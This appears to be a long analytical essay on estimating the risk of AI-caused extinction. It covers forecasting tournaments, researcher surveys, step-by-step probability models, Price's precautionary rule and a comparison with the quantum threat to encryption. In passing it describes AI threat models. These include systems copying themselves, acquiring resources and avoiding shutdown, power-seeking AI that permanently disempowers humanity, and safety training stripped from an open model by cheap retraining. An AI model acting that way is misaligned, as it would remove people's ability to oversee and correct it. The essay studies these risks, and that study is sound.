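| Precaution | Reduction in risk needed, present lives only | If the long future counts in full |
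|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars of US spending on AI safety and governance | About 0.0015 percentage points | Almost any reduction |
| 1% of US GDP a year for ten years | About 0.085 percentage points | Almost any reduction |
| Delaying beneficial AI by one year | Up to about 0.8 percentage points | About 0.0000001 percentage points |

The figure for delay comes from Bostrom's estimate that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. A one-year delay would lead to that many extra deaths only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the start. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.08 percentage points.

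Safety research on the scale that Shulman and Thornley propose is worth funding for the sake of people alive now on almost any non-negligible estimate of the risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP is justified on the same basis only if the money reduces the risk fairly effectively. A short delay in AI development could also be justified if safety research is progressing quickly. Most people alive now would die before a delay of many decades ended, so only the benefit to future generations could justify it. Refuges in which a few people could rebuild civilisation after a disaster also depend on that benefit. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for their descendants.

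Published figures on current spending cover only parts of it. Shulman and Thornley mention 20 million dollars in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation, compared with the 10 billion dollars over a decade that they allow for. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so they can't show how large the shortfall is.

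## Forecasts of AI extinction and how far they can be trusted

Jones's 1 per cent and Ord's one in ten both rest on informed people's beliefs about the risk from AI. Researchers have spent several years collecting such beliefs more carefully, and the results show at least as much about how hard the risk is to estimate as about how large it is.

### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

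The participants worked alone at first and then in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. Paying for accuracy was harder because forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked for decades. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best earned more.

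Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the medians below. In the tournament, extinction caused by AI meant that AI had reduced the world's population to fewer than 5,000.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

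The definition of extinction keeps the estimates in the first three rows low. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about 8 million people alive, so it would count only in the last row. Participants with low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to use resources to kill them. Participants with higher estimates replied that AI might use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

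The participants who scored best on reciprocal scoring were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for experts. This would be a reason to trust the lower figures if people who predict opinions well also predict distant events well, but nobody has shown that they do. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

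The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of all the experts in the tournament, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are probably more open than most to unusual ideas, and so more likely to give a high estimate.

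### Why discussion did not close the gap

Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions that would not be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

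The first of these findings can be explained without assuming poor judgment, since someone who thinks the danger comes from AI far more capable than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain without that assumption.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, and nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

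Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

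The effect on the sceptics could be larger than the average suggests. Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The two groups agreed more than is apparent from the headline figures. Both gave around a 90 per cent chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the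 future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450, so a large part of their disagreement about 2100 is about how fast change will come.

The rest of the disagreement seems to come from the two sides' starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It is hard to think of a discovery before 2030 that would let a neutral person decide which comparison to use.

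### What the resolved questions show

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and scores on three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

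The experts were not consistently more accurate than the superforecasters, so their record is not enough to conclude that they are right about extinction. On clean technology they did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue. Participants with better short-range records were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

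Faster progress would close only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is moving faster than expected could still give a probability one-sixth of the experts'. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems would do, and a score in mathematics can't settle it.

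The tournament's figures are now mostly of historical interest, because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer ones, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

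The AI experts on the 2022 panel gave 12 per cent with no condition attached, so the figures don't suggest that four years of rapid progress have made experts more alarmed. They also don't show that experts have become less alarmed, because the two panels consist of different people.

The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70 per cent and experts at 62 per cent, so even the superforecasters accept that AI can do serious harm.

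### Surveys and the wording of the question

A survey can reach thousands of people, but each may spend only a few minutes on the question. The best-known series comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 15 per cent of those contacted. People usually quote that round's median estimate of about 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, as AlexChalk (2025) does in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

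Respondents to the survey received different versions of some questions. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, with a median of 5 per cent. Another estimated the chance that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, with a median of 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should not be higher. It was probably higher because mentioning a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

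A similar thing happened with dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance they gave that every occupation could be fully automated didn't reach 50% until 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect a real difference between tasks and jobs, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

The low response rate would skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare replied at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of people who took part was broadly representative, but their opinions may still differ from those of the 85 per cent who didn't reply.

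Wording had the largest effect on the general public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the tournament's organisers asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts who had already formed a view and on superforecasters used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100.

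Some figures that look comparable measure different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of turning catastrophic. They counted a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of losses or severe damage to democracy as catastrophic. The choice of respondents affects the results as much as the definition does. When 59 leading figures in AI safety answered a survey in February 2026, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. They know the arguments well, but many went into the field because they found those arguments convincing.

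Even careful organisers sometimes misreport forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct the first report of its expert panel because the report had presented predictions of how other panellists would answer as predictions about AI.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability of AI extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability and find that none works in this case.

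An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Those records provide a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one closely enough. Humanity has never encountered a machine more capable than itself, and analogies with extinct animals or earlier technologies seem too loose to yield a number. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

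A risk can sometimes be estimated without past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid striking the Earth because they understand orbits and can count asteroids of different sizes. AI researchers have no similarly tested theory for predicting from a system's design what it would do with great power.

That leaves personal judgement, which has no record of past extinction forecasts to be checked against. Scoring also works badly for rare events in general. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose one person gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first scores 0.0001 and the second almost exactly 0. The first forecast may have been ten thousand times too high, but the penalty is too small to notice among ordinary errors.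 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed the tournament, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a political reason. They argue that when a government restricts what people may do, for example by preventing companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Forecasters' intuition that the risk is 3 per cent is a weak justification, particularly when other forecasters' intuition is that it is 0.38 per cent.

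Most of this seems right as a description of the evidence, but it is less clear what a government should do about it. A minister who declines to name a probability still has to accept or reject each proposal. A minister who rejects Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme because the risk is unknowable is acting as if the programme would reduce the risk by less than the roughly 0.0015 percentage points needed to break even, perhaps without having considered whether it would.

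In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander named one version of this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He applied the name to an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen that nobody can predict the effects of a change as large as AI, and that we should go ahead with it. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that its crew was hostile, but that would not be a reason to stop worrying.

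Alexander's point refutes the view that ignorance is evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite hold that view, because they favour policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks. But they also say that heavy restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. That too is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, and it has no more of a reference class than the forecasts they reject.

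Not knowing whether AI will kill everyone isn't a reason to put the chance at 50 per cent either. The same reasoning would give 50 per cent each to an asteroid, a plague and an alien attack, and the total would exceed 100 per cent.

A researcher commenting on an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests a more practical approach, which is to start from the thresholds for particular decisions, as the break-even method does. For example, spending 1 per cent of US GDP for ten years has to lower the risk by about 0.085 percentage points to break even. That is more than a fifth of the risk if the chance of AI extinction is 0.38 per cent, but less than a thirtieth if it is 3 per cent. The 10-billion-dollar programme would need to remove only about 0.4 per cent of even the smaller risk. These figures make both programmes look more worthwhile than they are, because they treat all the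 risk up to 2100 as if it fell within the ten years of spending. Even so, the dispute between experts and superforecasters matters a good deal for the expensive programme but little for the cheap one.

Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study held this view. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high.

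A government can also ask experts for something other than a probability, as Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. It would still need a rule for turning their answers into a decision.

### Estimates built from steps

Instead of guessing the risk in one go, a forecaster can divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

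1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans and understand their situation well enough to gain power: 65 per cent.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some systems seek power and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth: 65 per cent.
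5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The first four probabilities multiply to about 14 per cent, and all six multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

This method lets critics say which step they reject, but the result depends on how the author divides the path. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so a longer list tends to give a smaller product. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give about 11 per cent, and twenty give about 1 per cent. The estimate also leaves out every route to catastrophe that doesn't pass through the listed steps.

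Both errors make the risk look too small, but only because the listed steps lead to catastrophe. If the list instead contained ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, at 80 per cent each, the chance of survival would be 11 per cent and the risk 89 per cent. Cautiously assigning 80 per cent to each step can therefore produce a low or a high estimate of the risk, depending on which outcome the steps lead to.

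In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Science may never manage to make AI extremely powerful, or people may ban the research that would. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may be compatible with our survival, or we may be able to reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the product of their four chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

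With illustrative numbers, and the same chance of success for every story, the results are:

| Chance that each story succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |

To be confident that the risk is negligible, you need to be very confident in at least one of the stories or fairly confident in several. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying which story they rely on.

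The condition "if the earlier ones fail" is easy to forget. Intense competition between AI companies, for example, would make a ban less likely, leave less time to get the systems' goals right and weaken oversight, so the stories might fail together. If the first story has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and each later one has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 26 per cent. A forecaster who gave each of the four an independent 50 per cent chance of failing would get 6.25 per cent.

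The list could also be incomplete, which would make the result too high. The tournament argument about people in remote places doesn't fit neatly into any of the four stories, because it describes a hostile AI that is at large but fails to kill everyone. If a fifth story like this had a 50% chance of success after the other four failed, it would halve every figure in the table.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warns that an average is misleading when the forecaster is unsure of each step in the estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred. Multiplying such uncertain steps usually produces many possible worlds with a low risk and a few with a very high one.

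Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The average is 3.45 per cent, although the risk is probably only 0.5 per cent. Expected-value reasoning uses the average for a decision that has to be made today, because most of a precaution's value comes from the case where the risk is 30 per cent. Bates's way of presenting the result is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because finding out which figure is correct would be very valuable.

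### Whether the future is ours to predict

The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing, objects that p(doom) presents a matter of choice as fixed. Unlike an asteroid's path, the risk from AI depends on what companies build and what governments allow, which may in turn depend on how dangerous people believe AI to be.

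If a forecast already factors in the chance that governments will take precautions, using it in the break-even rule undervalues those precautions. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 12 per cent if nobody takes strong precautions and 3 per cent if governments do, and gives governments a two-thirds chance of doing so. The forecaster's p(doom) is one-third of 12 plus two-thirds of 3, or 6 per cent. But p in the break-even rule is the risk *without* the precautions, which is 12 per cent. The precautions remove three-quarters of that, or 9 percentage points. Using the quoted 6 per cent instead would give 4.5 points, half their actual value.

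In the 2023 study, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk. If a government paid less attention because the estimates had fallen, it would remove part of the reason they fell.

Nielsen's objection applies more to quoting a single number than to forecasting in general. Climate scientists handle a similar difficulty by giving separate projections for different levels of emissions. The 2026 panel did something comparable when it asked about slow and rapid progress, although neither scenario is a policy. Asking the same experts for the risk with and without a particular law would give a government a figure it could use, if their answers were reliable.

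### When the argument itself is wrong

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared its collisions would create a black hole or another object that could destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth and other bodies in space still exist. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg accept this as a good argument, but ask how far anyone can trust a very small probability that rests on an argument.

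Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The total probability of disaster is

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that one argument of this quality in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative. Then:

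- If the argument is sound, it contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
- If it is flawed, it contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so calculating that figure more precisely would barely change the total. A second argument based on different physics would help much more. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the larger risk applied only when both were flawed, the total would fall to about two in a billion. Hybrid encryption works on the same principle.

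Flaws in careful work are common enough to matter. Ord and his co-authors use the retraction rate of scientific papers as one rough guide. They also cite the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, whose designers assumed that one of the bomb's two forms of lithium would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

The least certain input is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument isn't evidence of danger, so it only returns us to what we would have believed without the argument. Someone who would already have put the collider's chance of destroying the world at one in a billion has no reason to change that estimate if the argument turns out to be flawed.

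For AI, the correction applies first to the very low forecasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. If their reasoning has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and the AI experts' 0.02 per cent is right in that case, the combined probability is about 0.0003 per cent, three times as high but still very small.

The same formula pulls very high estimates down. Let A now be the claim that a certain argument for doom is sound, and suppose that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent. Someone who gives the argument a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 1 per cent, should say

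**0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.277**

or about 28 per cent. To believe that the risk really is 90 per cent or more, a person would have to be almost certain of a chain of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet, or have some separate reason to expect catastrophe even if the reasoning fails.

Doubt about an argument can raise a low estimate by a much larger factor than it cuts a high one. The possibility of a flaw multiplied the collider figure by a thousand, while a 70 per cent chance of a flaw divided the doom figure by about three. Even if the risk were only 0.1 per cent should the argument fail, a person would have to give the argument about a 1 per cent chance of being sound to bring the 90 per cent estimate down to 1 per cent. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study may be about that doubtful, since as a group they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were of much use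 in forecasting. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and neither group has a track record with them.

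## Comparing AI risk with the quantum threat

Two people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of a hundred may still agree that it is too high to ignore. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted the rule to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that scientists and journalists would have no excuse for forgetting it.

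### Price's rule, from the Challenger to AI

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed after a cold night. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned their managers of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, with the forecast below freezing, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

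After the Challenger disaster, NASA's management said that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

Price admits AI is a harder case. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas the AI researchers who signed warnings in 2023 were worried about systems that nobody had built. NASA also had a procedure for weighing its engineers' advice, even if it failed, and AI had nothing comparable. Price therefore thinks some responsibility falls on influential bodies such as scientific journals.

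That is why Price objects to Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI, weakens the case for regulating technology firms and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Price replies that the journal lacked the expertise to dismiss the fears of leading researchers, and that people can work on present and future risks together. His reply is fair, but it doesn't address the editors' claim that talk of doomsday itself does harm.

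Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year work out to roughly one accident per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38 per cent, is 38,000 times this limit, and even their median for 2030, one in a million, is ten times this limit.

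But the right limit depends on more than the size of the disaster. If an air accident kills 200 people, the risk of killing 8 billion would have to be about one in 400 trillion to match the expected deaths from one flight. However, people accept some risk in flying because flights are useful, and AI might do far more good than one flight. In the break-even rule, p > C / (r × L), Price considers only L, and a larger loss doesn't lower the threshold if the cost of the precaution, C, rises in proportion.

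Waiting for warmer weather would have cost NASA little and would probably have removed most of the danger from the cold, so the Challenger case had a low C and a high r. Precautions against AI may have a higher C and a lower r.

Price also says the burden of proof should fall on people who want to set the risk aside. In a comparison he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so bad, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Both institutions are sensible, and AI policy contains cases of both kinds. Funding research into a possible danger is like admitting a patient for tests, while forbidding companies to build something is closer to a conviction and needs better evidence.

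In *Better secure than sorry?*, Eline de Jong applies an earlier (2022) statement of Price's rule to quantum computers, so the same principle has been used in both debates. She contrasts a false alarm with a missed one, which she calls "false relaxation". She finds the rule plausible but notices the same gap, that it gives little guidance on how to weigh one error against the other.

### The analogy as an argument

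No published work appears to use the replacement of encryption as an argument for precautions against AI. The closest argument goes from AI to quantum computing instead. The Next Web (2022) describes an article in which two commentators, Wadhwa and Kop, argue that the world failed to regulate AI and should not repeat the mistake with quantum computing.

Other writers reason about AI in much the same way as cryptographers do about quantum computers. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preparations should be ready by the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10 per cent chance of existing, instead of the date when it has an even chance. Valsorda likewise wants engineers to prepare for a machine that may well not exist in 2030. The analogy combines such arguments, and no particular author deserves the credit or the blame for it. It has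 four premises:

1. If the harm comes, it will be very large.
2. Nobody can show that its probability is low enough to ignore.
3. Preparation takes years, and clear proof of the danger may come too late.
4. A precaution is available that would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs.

The conclusion is that we should take the precaution now, even if the harm will probably never come.

The first three premises give a reason to look for precautions, but taking one is justified only if the fourth also holds. Governments act as if all four hold for encryption. Someone who agrees with governments about encryption can't reject every AI precaution just because a catastrophe is improbable, but can still argue that one of the premises fails for AI. The table compares the two cases on the points most relevant to the premises.

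| | Quantum computers and encryption | AI catastrophe | Stronger case for acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of harm | Proven, if somebody builds the machine | Contested, even if very capable AI arrives | Encryption |
| Tested remedy | Published standards, with hybrids as a hedge | Research and partial safeguards | Encryption |
| Cost of precaution | Money and staff time | Anything from cheap research to years of delayed benefits | Encryption, except for the cheapest AI measures |
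| Harm already accruing | Probably, through recorded messages | Smaller harms, but not the catastrophe | Encryption |
| Recovery from the loss | Possible for systems, impossible for exposed secrets | Impossible after extinction | AI |
| Warning signs | Public progress in hardware, but perhaps secret machines | Public incidents whose meaning people dispute | Neither |
| Protection by one actor alone | Often possible | Possible for research, mostly impossible for a slowdown | Encryption |

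### A proven mechanism and a contested one

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break today's public-key encryption. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Gidney adds that Shor had shown by 1996 that a quantum computer could in principle work despite errors. Whether and when anybody will build such a machine remains uncertain.

An AI catastrophe is subject to a further uncertainty, because very capable AI might arrive without causing one. Even assuming that AI can cheaply replace human labour by 2070, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and its AI experts put it at 6 per cent. By contrast, if a CRQC is built, the probability that it could break a vulnerable key is close to 100 per cent.

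In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) compares the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) to climate science in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus took until the 1980s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at this "toy model stage", and may be harder to improve because nobody can predict in detail what a much more intelligent system would do.

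Nielsen is nonetheless worried, and his main fear doesn't depend on AI escaping control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. If there is, AI that makes scientific expertise available to everyone could put it in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made nerve gas in the 1990s hoping to bring about the apocalypse. Refuting the idea of rogue AI would therefore not refute the whole argument for AI risk. But this second route to catastrophe also depends on an unproven step, the existence of such a recipe. Nielsen says that none is known, and he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about whether one exists.

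Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize such unproven steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk "speculative" if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

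AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the distinction because forecasters of nuclear war have no agreed model either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more.

The quantum threat is also speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, yet few people think governments should ignore it. If Leonid Levin is right that quantum computing is a hoax, the true risk to encryption from quantum computers is zero, and further experiments might eventually show this. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that encryption is different because the mechanism is proven and the remedy is affordable. Those differences are real, but they concern the evidence for AI risk and the cost of reducing it, and calling the risk speculative adds nothing to either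 objection.

### Remedies that might backfire

Cryptographers test replacement encryption methods by trying to break them, and AI has recently become a powerful tool for doing so. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. At best, the algorithms that survive will deserve more confidence than they otherwise would, but at worst, AI will undermine all of the hard mathematical problems on which such encryption could depend.

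The remedy also has gaps. One reader of Aaronson's blog needs signatures that many parties produce jointly, and complains that none of the prototypes would work. The reader expects any suitable scheme that does arrive in time to be too new to trust. Still, an organisation that uses a hybrid scheme for key agreement is very unlikely to end up less secure than before.

Nobody can promise this about AI. The main technical remedy is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nielsen argues that much of this work may increase the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to behave better. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s out of concern for safety. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped start a race to build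 more powerful systems.

Safeguards can also be easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking to cause a pandemic.

Nielsen's critics answer that nobody wants uncontrolled superintelligence, and he agrees that alignment may be necessary. But he objects that companies will pay for alignment work anyway because it improves their products, while governance and defences against dangerous technologies get too little funding. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and hopes he is wrong.

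His doubt affects r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. Suppose a research programme has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 5 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 5 per cent. On average the programme cuts the risk by 1 per cent, so its break-even probability is five times as high as if the 5 per cent cut were certain. If the two chances were equal, the average cut would be zero, and the programme would not be worth funding at any probability of catastrophe.

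### What precaution costs

De Jong found no solid estimate of the total cost of migrating to new encryption. The US estimate of 7.1 billion dollars covers only federal agencies. According to TechRadar's *Forget AI*, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that spending on post-quantum cryptography will compete directly with investment in AI. An organisation that moves too early may also have to pay twice, because a new quantum algorithm could make the replacement encryption obsolete before anyone has finished installing it.

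All of these are costs in money and effort. Replacing encryption does not slow down quantum computing, so nobody has to give up the new materials or medicines that quantum computers might help discover. When a reader suggested that every year of delay to the technology leads to millions of deaths, Aaronson couldn't tell whether the reader was joking. He noted that people often say this about AI and could conceivably say it about quantum simulation too.

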